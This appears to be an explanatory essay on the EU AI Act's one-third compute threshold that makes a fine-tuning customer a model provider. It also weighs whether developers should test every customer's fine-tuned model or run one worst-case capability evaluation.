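The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a customer who fine-tunes such a model generally becomes a provider too if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, which leaves it some room to judge unusual cases.

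A customer that crosses that threshold must document the modification, including any new training data, but doesn't take over the original developer's documentation duties. If the original model poses systemic risk, the customer also takes on the safety duties for such models. Below the threshold, the duties of a model provider stay with the developer. The customer can still have other duties under the Act for the product it builds, such as a hospital's system for making medical decisions.

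Ordinary API fine-tuning jobs use far less than a third of the original training compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning leaves N unchanged, so its share of the original compute is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of original training tokens. Developers of closed models rarely publish D, but if a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning would have to use 5 trillion to reach a third.

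| Job | Training tokens | Share of original compute | Times below one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's billing codes | 3 million | 0.00002% | 1.7 million |
| One pass over a 1-gigabyte file | 250 million | 0.0017% | 20,000 |
| A very large job, such as Genie's | 5 billion (assumed) | 0.033% | 1,000 |

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's price of $25 per million tokens, a customer would have to spend $125 million to train on 5 trillion tokens. Training only an adapter takes somewhat less compute than the formula gives, and RFT takes about a third more per token because the model generates its attempts as well as learning from them. Neither difference matters when reaching the threshold would take this much training.

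If customers don't know and can't estimate the original compute of a model that poses systemic risk, under the guidelines they can set the threshold at a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes such risk. For a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token, one pass over the 1-gigabyte file takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10⁸), or 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about 1/11,000 of that threshold.

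The rule sensibly spares hospitals and small firms a developer's paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small amount of compute can add a lot of capability. Even Minerva's unusually heavy fine-tuning fell well below the rule's one-third threshold. An assessor therefore can't take a customer's legal status as evidence that its model is no more capable than the original.

The rules for model providers will therefore almost never require customers to test the capabilities of their tuned models. If anyone does the test, it will be the developer. The Code's definition of a model can include fine-tuned versions, so a developer who signs it and sells fine-tuning would find it hard to argue that it isn't responsible for those versions. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since August 2026.

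### Testing every tuned model or one worst case

A developer can test each tuned model before the customer uses it, or fine-tune the base model as extensively as it can and apply the result to every customer. OpenAI's framework is closer to the second approach, since it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when the company fine-tunes a model rated below "High".

The best reason to test each fine-tuned model is that it was trained on the customer's own data. A test team cannot reproduce a drug company's ten years of laboratory records, but it can measure how training on those records changed the model. OpenAI already rates some specialised models separately. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6 Cyber, which is built to find and exploit security flaws, "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). A customer's model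 trained on similar material could deserve its own rating too.

Cost is a weak reason not to repeat a test that a program can score. A thousand tasks with answers of 3,000 tokens each would cost about $40 on a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash at the August list price. That is more than the hospital's training job cost, but 10,000 such tests would cost only about $400,000. Tests cost far more when experts must read long answers or a model must work for hours in a simulated network, and those are often the tests that matter most.

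Refusals are a bigger problem, because the developer would have to repeat the customer's training on a helpful-only model to measure ability. That roughly doubles the compute for each job, and the customer's contract has to allow it. Chance also produces false alarms. If 1,000 tuned models each had a true score of 54, about 50 would reach 60 by luck on a test with 200 tasks, but probably none would on a test with 1,000 tasks.

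One worst-case test avoids most of this. Because the developer does the work only once, it can afford expert graders, a helpful-only model and many training runs. The result also arrives before customers get access, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or decide not to sell RFT. Tests of individual models come too late for that decision. But the worst-case estimate is limited by the testers' data and skill, and it becomes outdated as customers get better at fine-tuning.

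The developer should run the worst-case test first, because it can't learn what a determined customer could train by testing ordinary customers' models, however many it tests. It can then test individual models where its estimate is weakest: those trained on data from sensitive fields, in very large jobs, or through several rounds of tuning. If 2% of 10,000 jobs fit that description, it has 200 models to test. It should also test a random sample of the others, in case dangerous gains come from kinds of jobs it didn't expect.

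If none of 200 randomly chosen tuned models exceeds the worst-case score, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all tuned models do. Among 10,000 models, that could still be nearly 150, so the sample can't replace the worst-case test. If even one model exceeds the worst-case score, and the result holds up on new tasks, the developer has to redo the estimate for the base model, since other customers may be able to tune it to a similar level.
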